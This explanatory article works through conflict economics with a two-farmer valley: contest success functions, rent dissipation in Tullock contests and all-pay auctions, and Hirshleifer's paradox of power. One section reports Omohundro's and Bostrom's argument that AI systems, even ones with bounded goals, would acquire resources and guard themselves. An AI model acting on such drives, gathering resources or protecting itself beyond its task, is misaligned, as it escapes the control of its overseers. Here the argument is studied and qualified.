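# Production or Defense: What Conflict Economics Predicts About Arming by Rational Agents, Including AI with Bounded Goals

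## What do economists mean by a choice between production and defense?

Conflict economics studies agents who can gain wealth by producing it or by taking it from others, and who must guard what they have because no authority secures their property. The agents may be people, tribes, firms or states, and the same models cover nonviolent conflicts such as lawsuits, strikes and lobbying campaigns. Most of economics assumes that property is safe at no cost, so agents can only produce and trade. Conflict economists drop that assumption and ask how much a self-interested agent diverts from production to fighting and guarding.

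Two farmers live in a valley with no sheriff. Each has 100 hours to work in a season, and each hour of farming yields one sack of grain. If both spend all their hours farming, they produce 200 sacks. But either farmer can also spend hours making weapons, standing guard or raiding, and each of those hours means one fewer sack. If the first farmer spends 60 hours this way and the second spends 40, they grow 40 and 60 sacks. Together they harvest 100 sacks, half of what they could have grown, and who gets the grain now depends on who has more weapons.

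Economists use "arms" or "guns" to mean the resources used to seize or guard wealth, and "output" or "butter" to mean what the remaining resources produce. The defense burden is the share of an agent's resources that goes to arms, here 60 percent for the first farmer and 40 percent for the second. The term "arms" covers both attack and defense because the same weapons serve both purposes in the simplest models.

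In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), the American economist Jack Hirshleifer defined anarchy as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. The valley fits this definition. Hirshleifer insisted that anarchy is different from chaos. Two farmers who arm, watch each other and bring in a harvest every year live in anarchy, but their arrangement may be quite orderly. Sovereign states are the usual real-world example.

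### Where the idea came from

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto observed that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to appropriating goods that others have produced. In *The Dark Side of the Force* (2001), Hirshleifer quoted this remark to criticize his fellow economists for studying only production. He pointed out that "crime," "war" and "politics" do not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, long the standard textbook.

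The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo built what seems to be the first formal model of the choice in a 1954 book on economic development. In *Economics of Conflict* (2007), a survey of the field, Garfinkel and Skaperdas judged that this work had no discernible impact, in sharp contrast to Haavelmo's work in econometrics. The present literature grew mostly out of Hirshleifer's papers from 1988 onward and those of Herschel Grossman.

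Its central formula came from work on other subjects. Gordon Tullock used it in 1980 to study rent-seeking, which is spending to win a favor, such as a monopoly license, rather than to produce anything. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) traces the formula to a 1958 model of advertising budgets.

### From arms to outcomes

To work out what 60 hours of arms are worth against 40, a model needs a rule that turns each side's arms into its chance of winning or its share of what the two contest. Economists call this rule a contest success function. If G1 and G2 are the two sides' arms, the ratio form of the function is

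p1 = G1^m / (G1^m + G2^m)

and the other side gets p2 = 1 − p1. Only the ratio of arms matters, so doubling both sides' arms changes nothing. In the valley the ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. Raising 1.5 to the power m gives the first farmer's odds, which are 1.22 to 1 at m = 0.5, 1.5 to 1 at m = 1 and 3.375 to 1 at m = 3. As probabilities these come to 0.55, 0.60 and 0.77. The case m = 1 works like a raffle in which each hour of arms buys one ticket.

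The exponent m is the decisiveness of the conflict. The higher it is, the more a side gains from a small lead in arms. (Garfinkel and Skaperdas call it effectiveness, and Hirshleifer at first called it the mass effect parameter.) It also determines how the returns to arming change as a side arms more. When m is 1 or less, each additional hour spent on arms adds less than the hour before. When m is above 1, returns increase at first, so a side that is well behind has reason to either catch up or give up. At m = 3, returns increase until a side has about 79 percent of its rival's arms.

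One justification for this formula treats fighting as a noisy test of strength. Jia (2008), in *A stochastic derivation of the ratio form of contest success functions*, supposed that each side's performance equals its arms multiplied by a random shock, and that the better performance wins. If the shocks follow the inverse exponential distribution, a bell-like but lopsided curve, the result is the ratio form. A higher exponent m then means less noise. As m approaches zero, the outcome becomes pure luck, and as m grows without limit, the side with more arms becomes certain to win, however small its lead. On this reading, the weapons and the terrain determine m, and neither farmer chooses it.

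Stergios Skaperdas gave a second answer in 1996, when he showed that the ratio form follows from a few axioms. The main ones are that third parties' arms should not affect the odds between two rivals, and that multiplying everyone's arms by the same factor should not change the odds.

Replace that last requirement with another, that adding the same amount to both sides should leave the odds alone, and a different function follows. This is the difference form, also called the logistic form:

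p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(s(G2 − G1)))

In this formula, exp is the exponential function and s sets how much a given lead matters. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued that economists had wrongly ignored this difference form. With s = 0.04, one of the values he plotted, 60 against 40 gives the first farmer a 0.69 probability of winning. So does 1,060 against 1,040, whereas the ratio form with m = 1 makes that second contest almost even.

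The two forms differ most when one side has no arms. In the ratio form, an unarmed side loses everything to any armed rival, however weak. In the difference form, an unarmed farmer who faces 40 hours of arms still has a 0.17 probability of winning. Hirshleifer thought it was often realistic to give the unarmed side a chance, since a victor must find the spoils and carry them off, which takes effort even when nobody resists. He expected the ratio form to fit an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to fit conflicts with refuges, poor information and victors who tire.

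The choice of form matters because economists predict behavior by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose m = 1 and the whole harvest is open to seizure. Then 60 hours against 40 is not an equilibrium. The first farmer gets 60 of the 100 sacks, but if he moved ten hours back to the field, he would get 50/90 of 110 sacks, or about 61.

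A valley without arms is not an equilibrium either, at least in the ratio form. If neither farmer arms, each has 100 sacks. A farmer who spends one hour on arms while the other spends none would capture the entire remaining harvest of 199, so each has a strong reason to arm. Hirshleifer called this a crucial flaw of the ratio form, because unarmed peace does sometimes occur. In the difference form, the first unit of arms raises the probability of winning by only about s/4. For a fixed prize of 100 and s = 0.04, that increase is worth one unit, equal to the unit given up to make the arms, and further arms bring in less, so both sides can stay unarmed.

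Economists still use the ratio form as their standard tool, largely because it is easier to work with. In several common models, the difference form has no equilibrium unless the agents randomize. The prediction that rational rivals always arm at least a little therefore depends partly on the choice of formula, and it deserves less confidence than the predictions about when they arm more or less.

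Both forms treat the two sides alike, so equal arms mean equal chances. A defender behind a wall usually does better than that, though not always. A small change to the ratio form allows for it:

p1 = φG1^m / (φG1^m + (1 − φ)G2^m)

The new term φ (phi), a number between 0 and 1, is side 1's chance of winning when both sides are equally armed. If side 1 is a defender with 40 hours of arms against an attacker's 60, and m = 1, its chance of winning is 0.40 at φ = 0.5, as before. At φ = 0.6 the chance rises to 0.50, because the defender's advantage of position exactly offsets its smaller force, and at φ = 0.75 it rises to two in three. Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim used this version in 1995 to separate offense from defense.

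### Has anyone measured these functions?

Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2007 that, to their knowledge, nobody had estimated such functions empirically. That was perhaps a little too strong, since Rotte and Schmidt's *On the Production of Victory* (2002) had analyzed battles fought between 1600 and 1973 and found that superior numbers stayed crucial to success throughout. But they used a broader "military production function" that also includes leadership and morale.

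The position has improved only slightly since. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, still found few estimates. They considered data on individual battles the most suitable material. The main collection covers battles from 1600 to 1989 and includes military historians' ratings of factors such as morale, logistics and intelligence. Hao Jia had meanwhile turned to professional basketball, where data are plentiful, but he had to exclude every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, since coaches then rest their best players. He also had to exclude every game after March 31, when some teams have little left to play for.

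Those deletions point to a general difficulty in estimating a conflict's decisiveness, m, which Jia and colleagues discuss at length. Effort responds to how the contest is going, so simply comparing effort with results is misleading. Researchers also cannot observe effort directly, so they use troop numbers or casualties instead. The competing formulas tend to fit the same data about equally well. There are therefore no standard estimates of m for particular conflicts yet, and theoretical work mostly assumes values to show how the results would vary.

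### A chance of everything or a share for certain

The number p1 can be read as a probability or a share. With m = 1, the first farmer in a winner-take-all contest has a 0.60 probability of getting all 100 sacks and otherwise gets nothing. Under proportional division, he gets 60 sacks for certain. For example, over a season of raids, he might keep 60 percent of his own 40 sacks and take 60 percent of his neighbor's 60.

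A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average amount it can expect. It is indifferent between the two because the gamble yields an average of 0.60 × 100 = 60 sacks, the same as the share. This holds at every level of arms, so the agent chooses the same arms under both readings, and economists can solve one model and apply the answer to both. The equivalence fails when agents dislike risk. For example, a farmer who would starve after losing everything prefers the certain 60 sacks to the gamble.

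### Bounded and unbounded goals

The farmers so far have always wanted another sack. Their goal is unbounded, meaning that every additional unit of output serves it. A goal is bounded if a limited amount of resources can fully achieve it, so that any output beyond that adds nothing. For example, a farmer who wants 50 sacks to get through the winter and has no use for more has a bounded goal.

Such a farmer is not risk-neutral about grain. Given a choice between 60 sacks for certain and a 60 percent chance of 100, he takes the 60 sacks because they are sure to meet his need. If he needed 80 sacks, he would take the gamble, since 60 would be no use to him. The two readings of a contest can therefore lead agents with bounded goals to behave differently.

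The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves unless their designers prevented it, because resources and survival help with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the point in 2012 and 2014 and extended it to bounded goals, arguing that an agent with such a goal would not stop accumulating once it had enough. For example, an AI whose goal is to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them and counted them correctly, so it can always use more resources to check. Guarding the finished paperclips against theft would also raise its probability of success.

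The argument seems right, but it establishes only that a reason exists, and the reason may be small. Further resources now raise the probability of success instead of output, and an agent already 99 percent sure of success can gain at most one percentage point, however much it arms. But such an agent may also give up very little by arming. The farmer who needs 50 sacks and can grow 100 gives up nothing he wants when he spends his spare hours on guard.

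## How much of a fixed prize do rivals spend fighting over it?

When the two farmers armed themselves, they shrank the harvest they were fighting over. The arithmetic is easier if the prize has a fixed size. Suppose a landowner dies without heirs and leaves a granary of 100 sacks that neither farmer grew. Each farmer can spend hours on arms to win it, and each of those hours reduces the harvest from his own field by one sack. Nobody can seize what he grows there.

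Rent dissipation is economists' term for the fraction of a prize's value that rivals together spend competing for it. If the farmers give up 50 sacks to decide who gets 100, they dissipate half the prize. Their competition adds no grain to the granary, so the valley as a whole loses those 50 sacks.

### Equal rivals under the ratio form

Let n rivals compete for a prize worth V to each of them. Rival i spends Gi on arms and cares only about the average result, which is

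V × Gi^m / (G1^m + … + Gn^m) − Gi

He keeps adding arms as long as one more unit raises his expected winnings by more than the unit costs. He stops where the two are equal, so the derivative gives the condition

V × m × Gi^(m−1) × (sum of the others' G^m) / (sum of everyone's G^m)² = 1

The rivals are identical, so look for an equilibrium in which they all spend the same amount G. The others' sum is then (n − 1)G^m and everyone's sum is nG^m. Most of the powers of G cancel, which leaves m(n − 1)V / (n²G) = 1, and therefore

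G = m(n − 1)V / n²

Together the n rivals spend m(n − 1)V/n, which is a fraction m(n − 1)/n of the prize. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* derives the same formula and proves that no other equilibrium exists when m is 1 or less.

With two farmers and m = 1, each spends 25 sacks' worth of hours on arming. Each then has an even chance of winning 100 sacks, so his average net gain is 25. If they had split the granary without arming, each would have gained 50. The table shows the spending for a prize of 100.

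| Rivals | Each spends (m = 0.5) | Total (m = 0.5) | Each spends (m = 1) | Total (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 45 | 9 | 90 |

As the number of rivals grows, each spends less because his chance of winning is smaller, but their total spending rises toward m times the prize. At m = 0.5, they spend at most half the prize in total, however many rivals there are.

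The formula gives the level where spending settles, but not how rivals react to each other along the way. More arms on one side can lead the other to arm either more or less. With m = 1 and a prize of 100, a farmer's best reply to a neighbor with G units of arms is 10√G − G. If the neighbor has 4 units, the farmer should have 16. If the neighbor has 25, he should also have 25. But if the neighbor has 64, his best reply falls back to 16, because matching that force would take more resources than it would win.

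An advantage of position reduces spending on both sides. When the formula includes φ, which gives a defender better odds at equal arms, two rivals with m = 1 each spend φ(1 − φ)V. For a prize of V = 100, each spends 25 when neither has an advantage (φ = 0.5), 24 at φ = 0.6 and 18.75 at φ = 0.75. The favored side needs fewer arms, and the other side spends less because it is less likely to win. Both still spend the same amount, so position alone determines each side's chance of winning.

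### When a small lead is worth too much

Now suppose that m = 3, so that a small lead in spending greatly raises the chance of winning. The formula gives spending of 75 for each of the two farmers. Each would then spend 75 for an even chance of 100 and lose 25 on average, and he could avoid the loss by spending nothing. So 75 each is not an equilibrium. The derivative identifies an amount that is better than slightly higher and slightly lower amounts, but spending nothing can still be better than that amount.

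The same problem arises whenever m exceeds n/(n − 1), the point at which the formula's total reaches the whole prize. The limit is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and about 1.11 for ten. With three or more rivals, there may still be an equilibrium in which some stay out. At m = 1.8, for example, three equal rivals cannot all spend the same amount in equilibrium, but two can spend 45 each while the third does better by spending nothing.

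When m is above 2, two rivals cannot settle into an outcome where one quits. If one farmer quits, the other can win with almost no arms, so the quitter would gain by coming back with slightly more. Each then arms more than the other until one would again prefer to quit.

Instead of spending a fixed amount, each rival uses a mixed strategy, choosing his spending at random according to set probabilities. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, worked out these probabilities for spending in whole units (their R is the exponent m). In one of their examples, m = 3 and the prize is worth three units. Each rival spends nothing with probability 1/7, one unit with probability 3/7 and two units with probability 3/7. Against such a rival, all three amounts yield an average gain of 3/14 of a unit, so neither side can do better by favoring one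 of them. Together they spend 18/7 units on average, or 86 percent of the prize.

Rivals spend a larger percentage of the prize when the units of spending are smaller. For a prize worth Q units, Baye and colleagues showed that two equal rivals who use the same strategy together spend an average of at least 1 − 2/Q of its value, and that they spend its full value on average if they can choose any amount. This corrected the benchmark in a 1989 experiment by Millner and Pratt, who had compared their subjects' spending with a prediction of 150 percent. The correct prediction for their 80-unit prize was between 97.5 and 100 percent.

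Tullock worried that rivals might together spend more than the prize is worth. But in a Nash equilibrium, their expected total spending cannot exceed the prize. Any rival can spend nothing and lose nothing, so no rival's expected gain is negative. These gains add up to the prize minus expected total spending, so that difference cannot be negative either. The proof works for any value of m and any contest success function, provided that a rival who stays out loses nothing.

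### If the highest spender always wins

As m grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which every rival loses what he spent and the one who spent the most wins the prize for certain. *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders* (Hillman and Samet, 1987) solves this auction for rivals who value the prize equally.

No set of fixed spending levels is an equilibrium. A rival who spends something and loses would have done better to spend nothing, so in equilibrium all rivals who spend would have to be tied. But any tied rival could win outright by adding one more sack, and a lone spender could spend less and still win. If nobody spends anything, any rival could win the granary with a single sack.

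The mixed equilibrium for two farmers takes only a few steps. Let F(x) be the probability that the other farmer spends less than x. Spending x then brings an average gain of F(x)V − x. A farmer will choose at random only among amounts that give him the same average gain. That common gain must be zero, because the smallest amounts cost almost nothing and almost never win. So F(x)V − x = 0, and

F(x) = x/V

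Each farmer is equally likely to spend any amount between 0 and the prize's value, V. If he spends 30 sacks on a prize of 100, he wins 30 percent of the time, so his winnings average 30 sacks, the same amount he spent. Each farmer spends V/2 on average, so together they spend the whole value of the prize on average.

With n rivals, F(x) becomes (x/V)^(1/(n−1)) and each spends V/n on average, so the total again averages V. Hillman and Samet's main point was that the number of rivals doesn't change this total. Adding rivals does make the spending more uneven, though. With ten rivals and a prize of 100, each spends 10 on average but less than 0.2 half the time. In any given contest, most rivals spend very little and one or two spend heavily.

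All these totals are averages over many contests. In a single contest, the two farmers might choose 70 and 60 and spend 130 sacks over a granary of 100, or choose 20 and 10 and spend only 30. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries show in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* (1999) that two rivals in an all-pay auction together spend more than the prize half the time, and that the frequency falls only to 44 percent as the number of rivals grows without limit. An observer therefore cannot conclude that rivals were irrational unless they spend more than the prize on average, not just in one contest.

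In a war of attrition, the prize goes to whoever holds out longest, and the winner spends only as much as the last loser did before giving up. Hillman and Samet note that equal rivals together again spend the full value of the prize on average. But a single contestant can end up spending more than the prize is worth, which never happens in the all-pay auction.

### Is it fair to assume that rivals waste the whole prize?

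Early writers on rent-seeking assumed complete dissipation, meaning that rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth. In the best-known version, from 1975, Richard Posner held that competition for a monopoly uses up all the profit the monopoly brings. This assumption was convenient because data on lobbying spending are hard to find. If dissipation is complete, an economist can use the value of the monopoly to measure the waste.

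Franklin Fisher objected in 1985 that such contests are often open only to a few people with the right connections, so there is no reason to expect rivals to spend as much as the prize is worth. He also pointed out that some high profits come from doing a job better than others do, and nobody needs to have fought over those profits.

Hillman and Samet's result partly answers Fisher's first point, since two rivals in their contest are enough to spend the whole prize on average. But this depends on their rule that the top spender always wins. With m = 1, the same two rivals spend only half the prize. Hillman and Samet also assume that the winner takes everything, though they acknowledge that politicians often strike a compromise between competing groups.

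Their result also weakens when rivals dislike risk, because they then spend less than the full prize, however many there are. A minimum outlay lowers the total too. Suppose two rivals must each spend at least 20 to compete for a prize of 100, and nobody gets the prize if neither enters. Each then stays out a fifth of the time, and together they spend 96 on average. As the number of rivals grows, the total falls toward 80, whereas in the table above it rises.

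The assumption is easier to justify when anyone can join the contest. Suppose m = 1, the prize is 100 sacks and anyone who stays out can earn one sack elsewhere. With n rivals, each gains 100/n² sacks on average after spending on arms, so people keep joining until there are ten of them and each gains one sack. Together they spend 90 sacks on arms and give up ten in other earnings, for a total loss of 100. If outside earnings fall to a quarter of a sack, 20 people join, spend 95 sacks on arms and give up five in other earnings. The total loss is still the whole prize, but more of it goes to arms. Corchón uses this mechanism to explain why discovering natural resources can leave a country worse off. If the discovery lowers the return on productive work, more people turn to fighting over existing wealth.

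Bitcoin mining is probably the closest real case to the formula with m = 1. Miners' computers compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of transactions to a shared ledger and earns a reward. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the total computing power. When more power joins, the software makes the puzzle harder to keep new blocks arriving about every ten minutes. If every miner doubles its machines, nobody's odds change and the network pays out no more bitcoin. Under the formula, ten equal miners should together spend 90 percent of the reward on machines and electricity, and a hundred should spend 99 percent.

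Some real miners pay much less for electricity than others and so keep a profit. Miners also buy their machines long before they know what the reward will be worth, so their costs can exceed the reward for a while after the price of bitcoin falls. Their spending also makes the ledger expensive to tamper with, so it is not pure waste.

Lobbyists, by contrast, seem to spend little compared with what the political favors they seek are worth, a long-standing puzzle known as the Tullock paradox. Dickson et al. list proposed explanations, including risk aversion, differences in how much rivals value the prize, uncertainty about the number of rivals and the difficulty of lobbying as a group. The last can have a large effect. If a law would benefit every farmer in a district, each farmer weighs the cost of lobbying against only his own benefit. When each extra hour of lobbying costs the same as the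 one before, the formulas in Corchón's survey imply that a group of a thousand spends no more in total than a single member would alone.

So it is reasonable to assume that risk-neutral rivals will use up the prize's full value if entry is free and the total includes what entrants gave up elsewhere, or if a small lead nearly guarantees victory. When m is at or below 1, two established rivals are predicted to spend half the prize or less together. There are no standard estimates of m for actual conflicts, so it is often hard to tell which prediction applies.

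### Spending more than the prize is worth

The proof that rivals never overspend on average assumes that each one tries to maximize his own payoff. It no longer applies if behavior instead spreads because it beats the competition. Biologists call a way of behaving evolutionarily stable if, once everyone has adopted it, a single deviator cannot do better than the others. In a small group, a deviator can do better than the others by hurting them more than he hurts himself.

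Two farmers with m = 1 compete for a prize of 100. In equilibrium, each spends 25 and gains 25 on average. If one raises his spending to 50, he wins two times in three, and his average gain drops to 16.7 while his neighbor's drops to 8.3. He is worse off than before but ahead of his neighbor, so if others copy whoever is doing best, they will copy him. Spending stops rising when both spend 50 and neither gains anything on average. A farmer who then went back to 25 would gain 8.3, but his neighbor would gain 16.7, so others would copy the neighbor.

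Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003) worked out the general case in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*. Each of n rivals spends mV/n, which is n/(n − 1) times the Nash amount, so together they spend mV. Two rivals spend twice what they would in a Nash equilibrium, and ten spend about 11 percent more. The total exceeds the prize only if m is above 1. The formula holds only for m up to n/(n − 1), so the largest possible total is twice the prize for two rivals and about 1.11 times the prize for ten.

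Rivals can spend more than the prize is worth even when m is 1 or less if entering the contest has a cost. In *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) let each rival decide whether to pay a fixed entry cost and counted that cost as part of the spending. Suppose three rivals compete for a prize of 100 with m = 0.75, and entry costs 10. All three enter and spend 25 each on arms, so they spend 105 in total, including 30 on entry. In their model, some range of entry costs leads to overspending at every m for which the formula works.

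Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, questioned whether evolutionarily stable spending should be called overdissipation. He argued that nature has no outside source of prizes, so the losers must give up whatever the winner gains. With two rivals, one gains V and the other loses V, so the difference between winning and losing is 2V. Evolutionarily stable spending equals what rational rivals would spend if that difference were the stake, and it never exceeds the stake.

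This seems right for plunder. If two farmers each put 100 sacks at risk and the winner takes all 200, spending 100 between them uses up half the prize. A farmer who refuses to arm also loses his own sacks, so the proof that nobody can do worse than zero no longer holds. The argument is less convincing for the ownerless granary or a new government license, where the losers lose only what they spent. Two rivals with m = 1.5 would then spend 150 to win 100 and end up 50 poorer as a group.

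Each rival also spends 75 for an even chance of winning 100, and either could avoid the expected loss by spending nothing. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, considers the imitation behind the result implausible because people would be copying behavior that leaves them worse off than doing nothing. The prediction of overspending is most credible where rivals' survival depends on their rank and they cannot leave the contest.

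Contestants may also overspend because they overestimate how much their own effort affects the outcome. In *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) found that this overconfidence can push total spending above the prize. It always draws more people into the contest. A little more of it also raises spending when it is low relative to the number of players. Once it is high, more of it lowers spending, presumably because a contestant who thinks he has almost won sees little use in buying more arms.

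## How do rivals divide their resources when everything they produce can be taken?

In the fight over the granary, the 100 sacks existed whatever the farmers did, but with harvests, every hour a farmer spends on arms leaves less grain for anyone to take. The standard model of production and arms puts both harvests into one pool and lets arms determine who gets it, so a farmer has to fight even for the grain he grew himself.

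Side 1 has resources R1, puts G1 into arms and turns the rest into output one for one. Side 2 does the same with R2 and G2. Total output B is therefore (R1 − G1) + (R2 − G2). Side 1 expects to receive p1 × B, where the ratio form of the contest success function gives p1.

Suppose side 1 adds one more unit of arms. Its chance of winning rises by about m × p1 × p2 / G1, so its expected output rises by that amount times B. Total output also falls by one unit, but side 1 would have received only the fraction p1 of that unit. Set the gain equal to the cost, cancel p1, and the result is

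G1 = m × p2 × B

For side 2, the same steps give G2 = m × p1 × B. If both sides have the same resources R, each has an even chance and B = 2(R − G). Then G = m(R − G), and therefore

G = mR/(m + 1)

At m = 1, half of all resources go to arms. Each farmer spends 50 of their 100 hours on arms, so the valley harvests 100 sacks instead of 200, and each farmer expects to get 50 sacks. At m = 0.5, the share spent on arms falls to a third and each farmer expects 67 sacks. At m = 3, the share rises to three quarters and each expects 25.

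With m = 1, the farmers spend twice as many hours on arms as they did when they fought over the granary, although the pool in equilibrium is also 100 sacks. They arm more because a farmer loses only half a sack on average for each hour of arming, since his neighbor had an even chance of taking the sack he would have produced. In the granary contest, he lost a whole sack for each hour, because what he produced was his to keep.

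The model also has an equilibrium without randomizing at every value of m, while the contest between two rivals for the granary had none when m was above 2. A rival for the granary could quit and still keep what he grew, but a farmer in this model who gives up his arms loses his harvest too, so quitting is never attractive.

Each rival puts a larger share of his resources into arms as the number of rivals grows. With n equal rivals, that share is m(n − 1)/(1 + m(n − 1)). At m = 1, this is two thirds for three farmers and 90 percent for ten. *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* (Hausken, 2005) compares this pattern with contests over a fixed prize, where each rival spends less as others join. A newcomer to the valley brings his own labor, which could enlarge the pool, but each farmer then expects a smaller fraction of every sack he grows and has less reason to grow it.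 Arms per farmer level off only because the farmers still have to produce something worth taking.

### The paradox of power

Now suppose the farmers have different resources, with 140 hours for the first and 60 for the second. One might expect the first to arm more heavily and take most of the grain.

The two equations above rule this out. Dividing one by the other gives G1/G2 = p2/p1. If side 1 had more arms, the left side would be above 1 and the right side below 1. So the two must arm equally, and neither side's resources enter the comparison. Each spends m/(m + 1) times the two sides' average resources, which is 50 hours at m = 1.

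The richer farmer's defense burden is then 36 percent and the poorer farmer's is 83 percent. They harvest 90 and 10 sacks, and each expects to end up with 50 of the 100. If property had been safe, they would have had 140 and 60.

Hirshleifer (1991) named this pattern in *The Paradox of Power*. He explained that poorer contenders have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the conflict. The paradox has a strong form, in which the two sides end up with equal incomes, and a weak form, in which the gap only narrows.

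At m = 0.5, the poorer farmer is even better off without a sheriff. Each farmer spends 33 hours arming and expects 67 sacks, more than the 60 the poorer one could have grown in safety. Hirshleifer thought the paradox explained why politics sometimes moves income from the rich to the poor.

The strong form requires the poorer side to have enough resources to match its rival's arms. Each side's arms equal m/(m + 1) times the two sides' average resources, so the poorer side's total must exceed that amount. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give the equivalent condition that the poorer side must have more than m/(2 + m) of the richer side's resources. This minimum share is a fifth at m = 0.5, a third at m = 1 and three fifths at m = 3.

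### When do the rich get richer?

Below that limit, the poorer side puts everything into arms and still has fewer weapons than its rival. Suppose the farmers have 180 and 20 hours and m = 1. The poorer one spends all 20 hours making weapons. The richer one's best reply is to spend 43 hours on arms, which gives him a 68 percent chance of winning. He has nine times the poorer farmer's resources but can expect only about twice as much grain.

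| Resources | m | Arms | Defense burdens | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 and 60 | 0.5 | 33 and 33 | 24% and 56% | 67 and 67 |
| 140 and 60 | 1 | 50 and 50 | 36% and 83% | 50 and 50 |
| 180 and 20 | 1 | 43 and 20 | 24% and 100% | 94 and 43 |
| 160 and 40 | 4 | 61 and 40 | 38% and 100% | 84 and 15 |

In the last row, the richer side's lead grows: it starts with four times its rival's resources and ends with about 5.5 times its rival's expected output. Hirshleifer found that the richer side extends its lead only when the conflict is decisive enough, and one can calculate that threshold in this simple model.

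Suppose the poorer side puts everything it has into arms. If r is the ratio of the richer side's resources to the poorer side's, and x is the ratio of their arms, the richer side's best reply satisfies m(r − x) = x(x^m + 1). The two sides then divide output in the ratio x^m to 1, so the richer side's advantage grows if x^m is greater than r. At m = 3 no advantage grows, though an eight-to-one advantage stays exactly eight to one (with r = 8 and x = 2, both sides of the equation equal 18). An initial advantage can grow only if m is above 3, and even then the richer side ends up with less than it could have produced if nothing could be taken.

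Without good estimates of m, it is hard to say how often this happens. In *Anarchy* (2005), Skaperdas suggested that m was higher for the large armies and artillery of the Thirty Years' War than for the feudal levies of medieval Europe, but gave no figures. The paradox can also fail for reasons unrelated to m. *The paradox of power revisited* (Cruz and Torrens, 2019) models groups that fight each other while their members also fight among themselves. In this model, the paradox holds within groups but not between them.

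### Why the more productive side ends up weaker

Suppose both farmers have 100 hours again, but the first has better methods and grows four sacks an hour to his neighbor's one. An hour of arms now costs the valley four sacks if he makes them and one sack if his neighbor does. Call each side's output per unit of resources β (beta). The condition for side 1 becomes

β1 × G1 = m × p2 × B

and side 2's changes in the same way. Dividing one by the other gives

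G2/G1 = (β1/β2)^(1/(m + 1))

With a fourfold gap in productivity and m = 1, the more productive farmer spends 42 hours on arms and the less productive farmer spends 83, so the less productive farmer has twice as many arms and wins two times in three. The more productive farmer grows 233 of the 250 sacks they harvest but can expect to keep only 83, while the other grows 17 and can expect 167. If a sheriff had protected them, the more productive farmer would have had 400 sacks and the other 100.

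The productivity gap matters less in indecisive conflicts. At m = 0.5, the less productive farmer wins 61 percent of the time. As with the paradox of power, the resources each side starts with don't affect the odds, as long as both have enough left after arming to produce something.

In economic models with safe property, people who produce more earn more, but when output can be taken, the more productive can end up with less. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, use this reversal to question the common presumption that people with high incomes must be productive. They point to warriors, knights and lords, who consumed more than the peasants they ruled. Garfinkel and Skaperdas mention a milder version in modern organizations, where staff can compete for influence instead of doing useful work. An employee who is very good at the job gives up more useful work by spending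 the afternoon lobbying the boss.

Skaperdas also cites the repeated conquests of settled states by tribes from Central Asia. The medieval historian Ibn Khaldun built a theory of history on such conquests, in which rough warriors seize productive lands, grow soft and lose them to the next wave. This fits the model, but a tribe of riders may win because it is good at fighting, not because it is bad at farming. In the model, the outcome depends on how good each side is at producing compared with how good it is at arming. If the first farmer were four times better at both, the two would end up with equal arms. This may explain why industrial countries could often conquer poorer ones, since their factories could make rifles as well as cloth.

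The model also suggests why people might not invent things. When both farmers grow one sack an hour and m = 1, each expects 50 sacks. If one of them discovers the fourfold method, his expected income rises by 33 sacks and his neighbor's by 117. He would therefore spend at most 33 sacks developing it, although the discovery would be worth 300 sacks to him if property were safe.

Skaperdas and Vaidya go further, citing Francisco Gonzalez's finding that people may reject a better technology, even a free one, to avoid weakening themselves. Gonzalez's result comes from a model of incentives over time. The one-period example does not produce it, because the inventor still gains something. Skaperdas and Vaidya give the water mill as a possible case. The Romans had it by the first century AD, but it did not spread widely until the eleventh. Other causes, such as cheap labor, may also have slowed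 its spread.

### Peace and domination

With the ratio form, both sides always arm at least a little. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights*, showed that this isn't true of conflict in general. He found that two agents who meet only once, with no property rights, need not end up in conflict, and that one can dominate the other even when they cooperate.

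The conditions for peace are easiest to see for two sides that start unarmed and with even chances. Let d be the increase in a side's chance of winning from its first unit of arms. That unit brings the side d × B and costs it half of what the unit would have produced. Neither side arms if, for both of them,

d × B ≤ ½ × (the side's marginal product)

where the marginal product is the output that one more unit of its resources would add. This is sufficient for the difference form as well as necessary, because further arms bring even less. (The ratio form fails the test because its d is unlimited.)

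So peace requires that a few weapons make little difference. It also requires the two sides to have similar marginal products, because the side with the lower one is the first to gain from arming.

Suppose two farmers have 100 hours each and can grow two sacks an hour, and the first hour a farmer spends on arms raises their chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points (s = 0.008 in the difference form). With 400 sacks at stake, that hour gains the farmer 0.002 × 400 = 0.8 sacks on average. It also loses them one sack on average, because they would have had an even chance of keeping the two sacks they could have grown. Neither farmer therefore arms, and each gets 200 sacks on average.

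If one farmer instead grows three sacks an hour and the other only one, with everything else the same, the possible harvest is still 400 sacks. The first hour spent on arms would gain either farmer about 0.8 sacks, but the better farmer would lose 1.5 sacks from his expected share by not farming, while the worse farmer would lose only half a sack. So the better farmer makes no weapons, and the worse farmer spends about 65 hours making them. This gives the worse farmer a 63 percent chance of winning the harvest, or a 63 percent share if they divide it. He expects 210 sacks and the better farmer expects 125.

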